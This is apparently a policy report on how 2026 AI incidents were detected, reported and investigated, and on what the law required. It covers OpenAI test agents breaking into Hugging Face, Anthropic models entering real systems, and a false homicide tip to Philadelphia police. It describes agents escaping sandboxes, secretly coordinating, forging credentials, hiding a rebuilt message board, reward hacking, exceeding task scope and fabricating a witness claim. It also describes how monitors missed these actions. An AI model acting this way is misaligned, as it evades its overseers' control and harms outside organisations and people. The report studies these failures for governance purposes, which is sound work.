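The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck left messages for one another in the software service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They pooled their discoveries, reached the internet through previously unknown flaws and inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

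Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers but thought the grader would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

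### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through its monitoring software. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the incident to law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. At that point it could hardly have used California's channel for reports from the public, because those reports are supposed to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

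OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems led staff to start shutting down the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

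OpenAI's first public statement was only partly right to credit its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team discovered the activity on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in on its own systems, which ended six days before the alert.

There had also been warning signs inside OpenAI since May.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
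| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software service | OpenAI's incident responders; the service's maker learns of the flaw the next day |
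| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public; Hugging Face has also told law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity at OpenAI | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | The public |

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, after repairing the software service. The people who led that repair did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. It promised to notify the services' owners directly.

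### Why California did not require a report

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is probably because of how the law is worded. In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena applied the law to the case. They noted that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the break-in caused no injuries and limited financial loss.

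The fourth kind is deception by the model, and it has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but might also have just tried every available route. The public did not yet know whether the agents had hidden their efforts. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, since ExploitGym measures hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

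The hardest condition to meet was that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking skills make an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements to a model, and a break-in that injures nobody is far from mass casualties.

The details OpenAI published in August somewhat strengthen the case for reporting. The agents had forged administrator credentials, and after the July repair wiped out their message board, they rebuilt it in a less obvious form. A forged credential deceives a computer, but a lawyer could dispute whether it deceives the developer. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control, which an agency could cite as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. California's conclusion is defensible, but the text of the law did not require it.

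A report under SB 53 would have given the state little new information anyway. It would have been due on 4 August, if the 15 days started when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. OpenAI had already published nearly everything the law requires on 21 July, except the reasons the event qualified.

### What OpenAI told the European Commission

OpenAI informed the Commission before telling the public, according to EU officials in a news report carried by Euronext. The officials called this a bilateral notice. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the notice was a formal report under Article 55 of the AI Act.

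The Commission distinguishes between knowing about an incident and receiving an official report of it. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about a separate OpenAI incident, known as "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company, but that OpenAI had not filed an official incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

It is also uncertain whether Article 55 applied. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The main model in this case never reached the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, nevertheless consider the incident reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. The strongest ground for their view is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, took part, and one marketed model may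 be enough to bring the whole event under the Act. If OpenAI had tested only the main model, the same break-in might have been exempt.

The Act's definition fits data theft poorly, but the Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If this was a serious breach, the code gave OpenAI until 25 July to report it, five days after OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's notice came in time, but it met the code's requirements only if it included the details the code asks for.

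OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations, both voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), an article based partly on reporting by Euronews. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. For example, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

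Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If a court ruled that it does not, the AI Office could still ask about models on the market but would have a weaker basis for asking about tests like ExploitGym.

### How three other definitions would class it

New York's law was not in force in July 2026, the federal guidance did not exist yet, and the claim-based trigger is still a proposal. No official appears to have classified the break-in under any of these rules. The results below come from applying the rules' wording to the facts.

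New York defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so the break-in would probably have the same status under both laws. If New York did count it as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July, 72 hours after linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Under the federal guidance, the break-in is a control incident. OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack practice software, but not to leave the sandbox or enter another company's servers. One agent noted in its reasoning that the task did not cover Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board. The definition applies even though the break-in caused no physical harm and OpenAI never released the main model.

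The federal definition would also cover some of the earlier events. Agents had already broken their operator's limits when they reached the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, so that event would probably count as a separate control incident. An agent's unsuccessful attempt to get online on 8 May would probably count as a near miss. The guidance is voluntary, so OpenAI could have chosen not to report either event.

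Whether the break-in would have set off Ortega's claim-based trigger depends on which claims OpenAI would have made. Ortega would require a national security case only before public release, so the research model would not have needed one. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed one, but its case might have rested on the released product's safeguards, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. The break-in would hardly weaken a claim that those safeguards work, but it would refute a claim that the model cannot help to break into a real company's systems. If OpenAI had also written a case for internal testing, as Ortega suggests providers could, the break-in would have refuted any claim that the sandbox could contain the agents.

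| Rule | Was the break-in reportable? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | State officials' finding |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but others dispute that the Act covers testing | Bastians and Herbosch's argument |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | Application of the text |
| Federal control incident | Yes, though reporting is voluntary | Application of the text |
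| Ortega's claim-based trigger | Only if it weakened a claim OpenAI had made | Application of the text |

### The argument over SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the result on the choice of a narrower law, which he told Pho was a mistake. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate over it.

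SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, would have made a report of the break-in more likely but not certain. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, including those in which a model acted autonomously in ways that no user had requested. The break-in fits that description better than it fits anything in SB 53. But the state would still have had to decide whether the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which is close to the condition that was hardest to meet under SB 53.

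OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

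OpenAI's stated aim was to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that competitors may be less able than OpenAI to absorb the costs. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

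The suspicion is reasonable, but the Legislature could address much of it by limiting the new duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does with some duties. Smaller developers could then follow a lighter rule, though their models might be just as able to escape.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it leaves out the warning signs. In late June and early July, the agents took control of a service inside OpenAI. That takeover involved no third party's confidential information, so a law that used this definition would probably have required nothing of OpenAI until the agents turned to Hugging Face.

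The Legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 by early December. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the year's legislative session ended on 31 August, and the state government didn't recommend broader incident reporting until November. Newsom's planned executive order could prepare state agencies for new rules, but it could not change the definition in the statute.

CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on 16 November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the break-in. An incident can therefore fall below the reporting threshold and still be serious enough for the state to sue.

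OpenAI's August account could help both sides of the case. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents used previously unknown flaws. It had switched off the filters because a test with them on would have understated what the models could do. But OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The attorney general may be able to use these admissions, which gives other companies a reason to publish less.

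### What the voluntary investigations found

Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff described the incident at a security conference in early August, and the company published its technical report on 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its findings. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate report on how the models had behaved.

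OpenAI identified four patterns in that behaviour:

- The agents cheated to get a high score, which researchers call *reward hacking*.
- They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

The first pattern built up during training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also became more common during such a run. Some of the causes therefore arose well before the test, without anyone asking the agents to hack anything.

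OpenAI had software that monitors a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but was not running it on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

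OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. An agency would want to see corrective measures like these, but they apply only to OpenAI.

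The published accounts answer many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena raised in July, including how long the breach went undetected and whether there had been earlier incidents. They do not fully explain why the team that saw the agents' messages in late May did not alert the people who dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes behind its response. It has also said that, during other tests, its models accessed a few accounts on services it has not named.

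Outside scrutiny was uneven. METR and Redwood Research studied whether the models behaved as OpenAI intended (their alignment). CrowdStrike examined the security findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's side. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own decisions, such as letting the test continue on 27 June, unless the lawsuit or the Commission's questions reveal more.

### What one case can show about a threshold

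The Hugging Face case shows that SB 53's threshold can exclude a serious event. The company responsible, the law's author and the attorney general all treat the break-in as serious. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and according to Constantin, none of those escapes triggered the law either.

However, the case cannot show how many reports a lower threshold would produce. That depends on how often agents break minor limits, which companies have not published. The case was also unusual in that Hugging Face had good monitoring, kept detailed records and chose to disclose the break-in. The public might never have heard of it if the victim had been less capable, so the best-known cases are a poor guide to how many others there are.

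The Hugging Face break-in is also a poor case for judging whether a legal duty would make companies more open, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the break-in to its agents and told the public a day later, well within the ordinary deadlines in California, New York and the EU. A more informative case is the dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over for two months and used to exchange some 18,000 messages. Outside researchers discovered this, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything. The agents stole nothing, so neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's proposed amendment would clearly have required a report.

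If lawmakers wrote a new threshold to fit the Hugging Face break-in, it could easily miss the next incident. A trigger based on loss of control would cover both the wiki and the break-in, and could have led to a report in late May. But an earlier report might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's on-call staff saw some of the warning signs on 27 June and let the test continue. To do better, an agency would have needed people who could recognise what those signs meant and a way to get the test stopped.

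## Discovering an incident, keeping the evidence and finding the cause

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself and made it public. In many AI incidents, the victim doesn't notice, and the provider may not either. Legal reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, or later, so no deadline applies to an incident that nobody discovers.

### Three dates in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description"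 near the street named on the page, although the site described no suspect. The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not ban submitting forms altogether.

The tip was stored in the police department's records, but the email notifying the department went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police looked for the tip and found it only after Anthropic told them.

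The incident in this case occurred on 18 July and was detected 72 days later, on 28 September. Notification followed after another nine days, on 7 October. Hoefer uses the case to argue that incident reporting involves at least three different clocks.

No law on AI incidents appears to have required Anthropic to report the tip. If California's deadline of 15 days from discovery had applied, it would have fallen on 13 October, and Anthropic would have been six days early. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 1 October if Anthropic had recognised the incident on the day it found the tip, and Anthropic would have been six days late. Even a company that met New York's deadline would have left the police uninformed for more than ten weeks. Telling the police on the day of detection would have shortened the delay by nine days, while checking the logs every week, with a check able to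 recognise the problem, would have shortened it by at least 65.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay did little harm because the spam filter happened to catch the email. If a detective had read the tip in July, the police might have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned somebody who lived on that street.

### What else Anthropic found, and how

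The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out on 9 October. Anthropic's models had done four kinds of things that the company did not intend:

- They ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- They submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- They got round restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
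- They used link-shortening services to escape the limits of their own tool for fetching web pages.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

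The 20 incomplete visa applications belong to the second kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August. The first application was more than four months old by the time of the October disclosure.

The August applications are more worrying because Anthropic was tightening its tests that month. It had built a *classifier*, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a model that fills in a form on a public website may appear to be doing ordinary work, so a monitor built to catch escapes could easily miss it.

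Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Its search for those break-ins is the best evidence of how quickly a provider can find an old incident once it starts looking. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role at Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review the *transcripts* of its hacking tests, which record what a model read, wrote and did. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins.

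That search covered 141,006 test runs, but it was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out tests that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator that was going to review the incidents. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

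| Event | Occurrence | Detection by Anthropic | Notification of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August or early September | By 9 September |
| First three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review them. The search found the four known break-ins and nothing else as severe.

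This result is weak evidence about milder incidents. Anthropic had published it almost three weeks before it found the false tip. The search may not have included that test, or the reviewer may have seen the tip and ranked it as minor. Using Claude to review Claude's behaviour also carries some risk. If the models share a blind spot, such as assuming they may submit any web form, the reviewer might miss the behaviour the search is meant to find.

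### Whether a provider has to look

Anthropic searched its transcripts voluntarily, and only after another company's incident became public. A less careful company could have left its transcripts unread and discovered nothing, so the countdown to its reporting deadline would never have started.

US law puts little pressure on companies to look for incidents. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents, and must follow that framework. But the law sets no minimum, so a developer could promise very little. The EU AI Act requires more for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, their providers must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. This requirement, like the reporting duty in Article 73, will have little practical effect before December 2027. The EU's voluntary code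 of practice calls for providers of the most capable models to look for incidents.

The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 devotes two of its ten practices to detection. Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors, because an untested monitor can fail without anyone knowing. Some of the preparation that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend also makes detection easier. For example, they advise companies to keep agents off the network where possible and to send any traffic the agents do need through a single monitored gateway, so that staff have one place to watch.

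Partial monitoring can miss rare events. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some risky tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three break-ins involved six of the 141,006 runs. Two of them happened in a single run each, so a company that reviewed a random tenth of its transcripts would have a 10% chance of catching each one. The third took place in four runs, and the chance of catching at least one of those would be about 34%.

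A law could reduce the advantage companies gain by not looking for incidents if it started the reporting period when a company should have discovered the incident. US health-privacy rules already treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that the company knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, the Philadelphia police could argue that the reporting period started in late July, when Anthropic learned that its models were reaching real systems in one type of test and had good reason to check the others.

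Reasonable diligence is hard to define for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts. A court would probably expect more diligence for a test on live websites than for one in a sealed environment. An agency could give companies more certainty by setting a deadline for reviewing the transcripts of a risky test. A week would be long enough for automated review, judging by how fast Anthropic searched 141,006 runs.

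### What public records suggest about detection

The companies responsible seem to have detected few of the AI incidents that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. Companies' internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456.

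The researchers started with 1,365 records and removed those with little bearing on how companies manage systems in use, such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. A program then searched the remaining reports for keywords and other signs of compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It classified each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking evidence.

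The program found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1% of the incidents. There was no evidence of a report to an authority in 82.9% of the incidents to which the researchers thought Article 73 would apply. After the harm became public, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, usually under outside pressure.

In the study by Mumtaz and colleagues, 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves were at least partially compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the rest. This gap is partly circular, because the program used the way an incident was detected as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident detected by internal monitoring was likely to count as compliant. The comparison also rests on only 24 cases. Mumtaz and colleagues add that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

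The figures do not measure how often companies broke the law. Most of the incidents happened before the AI Act's duties applied, and a company may monitor its systems without any news report mentioning it. For data protection, the public record contained so little information that 92.2% of the relevant incidents could not be classified.

The 5% figure is probably too low for all incidents, because a company that finds a problem early can fix it before it reaches a public database. In the analysis of cloud services cited earlier, people reported well under half of the incidents, and automated monitors presumably caught most of the others. The safest conclusion from the study is that outsiders are usually the first to find the incidents that become public. It is therefore important that they can tell whose system was involved.

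### Tracing an action to a model

*Attribution* means tracing an action to the model that performed it and to the company operating that model. One of Anthropic's break-ins shows how long the trail can be. During a hacking test, the model Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. After failing to get a phone number, the model found a free email provider that didn't ask for one, opened the PyPI account and uploaded the program. In about an hour, 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

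If the security company had noticed the theft and tried to find the culprit, it could have traced the malicious program to a PyPI account, and the account to a free email address. PyPI's connection records might have led to servers used by Irregular, the firm that had built the test. Irregular could have said that the test was Anthropic's, and Anthropic would have been able to identify the model from its logs. Each step would have required a different organisation to have kept the right record and be willing to share it.

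In practice the tracing went from Anthropic's transcripts to the victims, as it did in Philadelphia. This works only if the provider reviews its transcripts, so GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents' actions.

One way to do this would be to give agents a digital identifier to present to the websites they use. A clinic or a police department could then see that a message came from an AI agent and whom to contact about it. This would help with an agent that behaves normally until it makes a mistake, like the one that sent the false tip. It would help less with an agent that opens accounts under false pretences, because that agent might not present its identifier. It would not help at all with an attacker who runs a published model on a private computer.

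A provider can use a monitored gateway to record every connection its agents make to the outside world, even if the agents don't cooperate. A victim who knows the time and network address of an intrusion could then ask the provider to check its records. An agency could send the same query to every large provider at once, so the victim wouldn't have to guess which one to ask. The records would be sensitive because, for commercial products, they would also reveal what customers do with their agents.

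### Which records to keep, and for how long

An investigator can rarely reconstruct an AI incident from the damage alone. The transcript shows what the agent read and did, but a complete record would also include:

- the network logs
- the exact version of the model
- the software and permissions around it
- the alerts that the incident set off and what staff did about them

An investigator who wants to reproduce an incident needs the same version of the model, and providers update their models often. An unreleased research model is especially easy to lose because no customer depends on it.

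The federal guidance includes a practice on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. Under this practice, according to Hoefer, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. Tamper resistance matters more here than in most investigations because an agent with access to the logs might be able to change them.

Once its delayed rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of these systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Anthropic's case suggests that six months is too short. Anthropic discovered the January break-in no earlier than August, at least six months after it happened. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed could have lost the only evidence, and neither the company nor the victim would have known about the break-in.

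Under the EU's code of practice, signatories should keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. This helps with incidents a company already knows about, but it doesn't protect the ordinary logs that may contain evidence of undiscovered ones. California's reporting rules set no retention period for such logs.

GovAI recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The best place to start is with logs from training and testing. They contain little personal information, so a company could keep them for several years without much risk to privacy, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened in tests. Logs of customers' conversations are harder, because data-protection law requires companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it, and a large archive of private conversations would attract thieves. A shorter period might be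 reasonable for these logs, with a duty to preserve everything relevant as soon as somebody reports a possible incident.

### From what happened to why

A root-cause analysis of an AI incident has to explain several failures, each of which requires different evidence. Anthropic's first three break-ins again provide examples.

| Question | Evidence an investigator needs | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
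| What did the agent do? | Transcripts and network logs | In the worst case, a model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data |
| What made it possible? | Settings of the test environment, messages between the companies involved | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the internet connection open |
| Why did the model do it? | Instructions, written reasoning, access to the same model, training records | The model had been told that it had no internet access, and some runs continued despite signs that the targets were real |
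| Why did nobody stop it? | Monitoring settings, alerts, staff decisions | Nobody was watching the tests in real time |

The second and fourth questions arise after any computer system failure, but the third is specific to AI, and Anthropic's answer changed within a month. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. At the end of August it blamed operational security and two alignment problems. One was *motivated reasoning*, in which the models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

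A separate incident supports the August view, because an accidentally open internet connection can't explain it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

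The models' written reasoning offers some clues about why they acted. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the program would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because its computer's clock showed 2026. In another of the break-ins, a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in.

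A model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does. It can leave out something that influenced the model, or justify a choice the model would have made anyway. Training can make this worse if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to hide reasoning that looks bad. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that it had done it by accident in a fraction of its training runs. An investigator would need the provider's training records to know whether the model in question had gone through such a run.

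Investigators can test an explanation by running the same model again under slightly different conditions. Suppose Mythos 5 repeats the PyPI exercise a thousand times with its original instructions, which stated that it had no internet access, and uploads the program in 40 runs. In another thousand runs, the instructions tell it not to use the internet, and it uploads the program in two. The wording of the instructions would then be an important part of the cause. If the numbers were about the same, the investigators would have to look for another cause. Anthropic is using this method, along with *interpretability* research, which tries to read a model's internal state directly.

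To find out whether training had caused the break-ins, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour. It doesn't establish that such rewards caused the real break-ins, since the public models had much better training. Anthropic claims only that flaws in training probably contributed.

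Current methods therefore leave open why Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation. It may have been honestly mistaken, or it may have settled on the belief that let it finish the task. The transcript would look much the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions would help an honestly mistaken model. A model that believes whatever is convenient needs different training and, until then, a test environment that stays closed whatever the model believes. When the cause is uncertain, it is sensible to apply both remedies, as Anthropic has begun to do.

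### Who should investigate

A provider can investigate its own incident faster than anyone else. Anthropic found three break-ins in one day because it already had the transcripts, the models and staff who understood both. But it also decided what to search, how to describe the cause and which transcripts to publish. In the same article, it described the incidents as mainly operational and compared them favourably with OpenAI's. Anthropic deserves credit for its later correction, but readers had no way to check the first version.

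An outside body chosen by the provider adds some independence. In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. Preparing for the review brought the January break-in to light before the review was finished. Still, METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show. The access described in July did not include training records or messages between staff, which an investigator would need to answer the last two questions in the table. An evaluator that depends on companies for access to future models may also hesitate to criticise them harshly, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

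An agency with legal powers could demand those records, question staff under oath and get information from Irregular and the victims. It could also compare incidents at several companies and notice, for example, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both looked for real targets when they got stuck on a test. Its main weaknesses are slowness and a lack of skill. A company that faces a powerful agency may also communicate through its lawyers.

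In September 2026, GovAI recommended that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argued that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons but were too narrow to answer some important questions. It also noted that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation, even when a company has notified the authorities.

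One objection to a full inquiry is that somebody has to read the transcripts and repeat the experiments, which takes engineers away from repairing the fault. This is a good reason to investigate only a few incidents each year. The false murder tip, for instance, hardly needs its own inquiry, since Anthropic has identified the gap in the instructions and turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it trusts its monitoring. A break-in at another company does need one, because without it other companies are left to repeat the mistake, and the expense would be small for a large developer.

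Secrecy is a more serious problem, because transcripts of a break-in can contain working attack methods and the victim's data, and training records are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts in July to protect the organisations affected. These are reasons not to publish everything, but an investigator can read a document without publishing it. METR's planned access to all the transcripts suggests that companies can accept such access when they trust the investigator.

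The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few skilled investigators. Few people outside the leading companies know how to examine a frontier model, and the companies can pay them far more than a government can. But an agency doesn't have to employ all its investigators. It could appoint METR or a similar organisation to investigate, pay for the work with a fee from the developers, and use its own powers to get the records. The company under investigation would no longer choose its investigator or decide what the investigator may see.

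## How other industries turn accidents into safety rules

Finding the cause of an incident makes other companies' systems safer only if those companies also make changes. US agencies have worked to bring about such changes for decades in nuclear power, aviation and biological research, and since 2021 in automated driving. They can act within days of a serious accident, but they have usually taken several years to make a general rule.

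### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives incident notices from nuclear plants, investigates the causes and writes the safety rules. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a plant must notify the NRC within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an event, depending on its severity, and then keep it informed about whether the response is working. Investigators interview key staff and read the operating logs and safety procedures.

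In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a research programme on fire safety, which led to new rules for plants in 1980, more than five years after the fire.

The NRC reacted faster to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Within days it sent instructions to other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer. Later it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and began to calculate the probabilities of different accidents. The resident inspector programme dated from 1977 and the NRC expanded it after the accident, though Ortega presents the inspectors as a result of the meltdown.

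Three Mile Island also shows what can happen when an agency learns of an incident but the lesson doesn't reach other operators. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The NRC and the manufacturer knew about the event, but nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

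### Aviation

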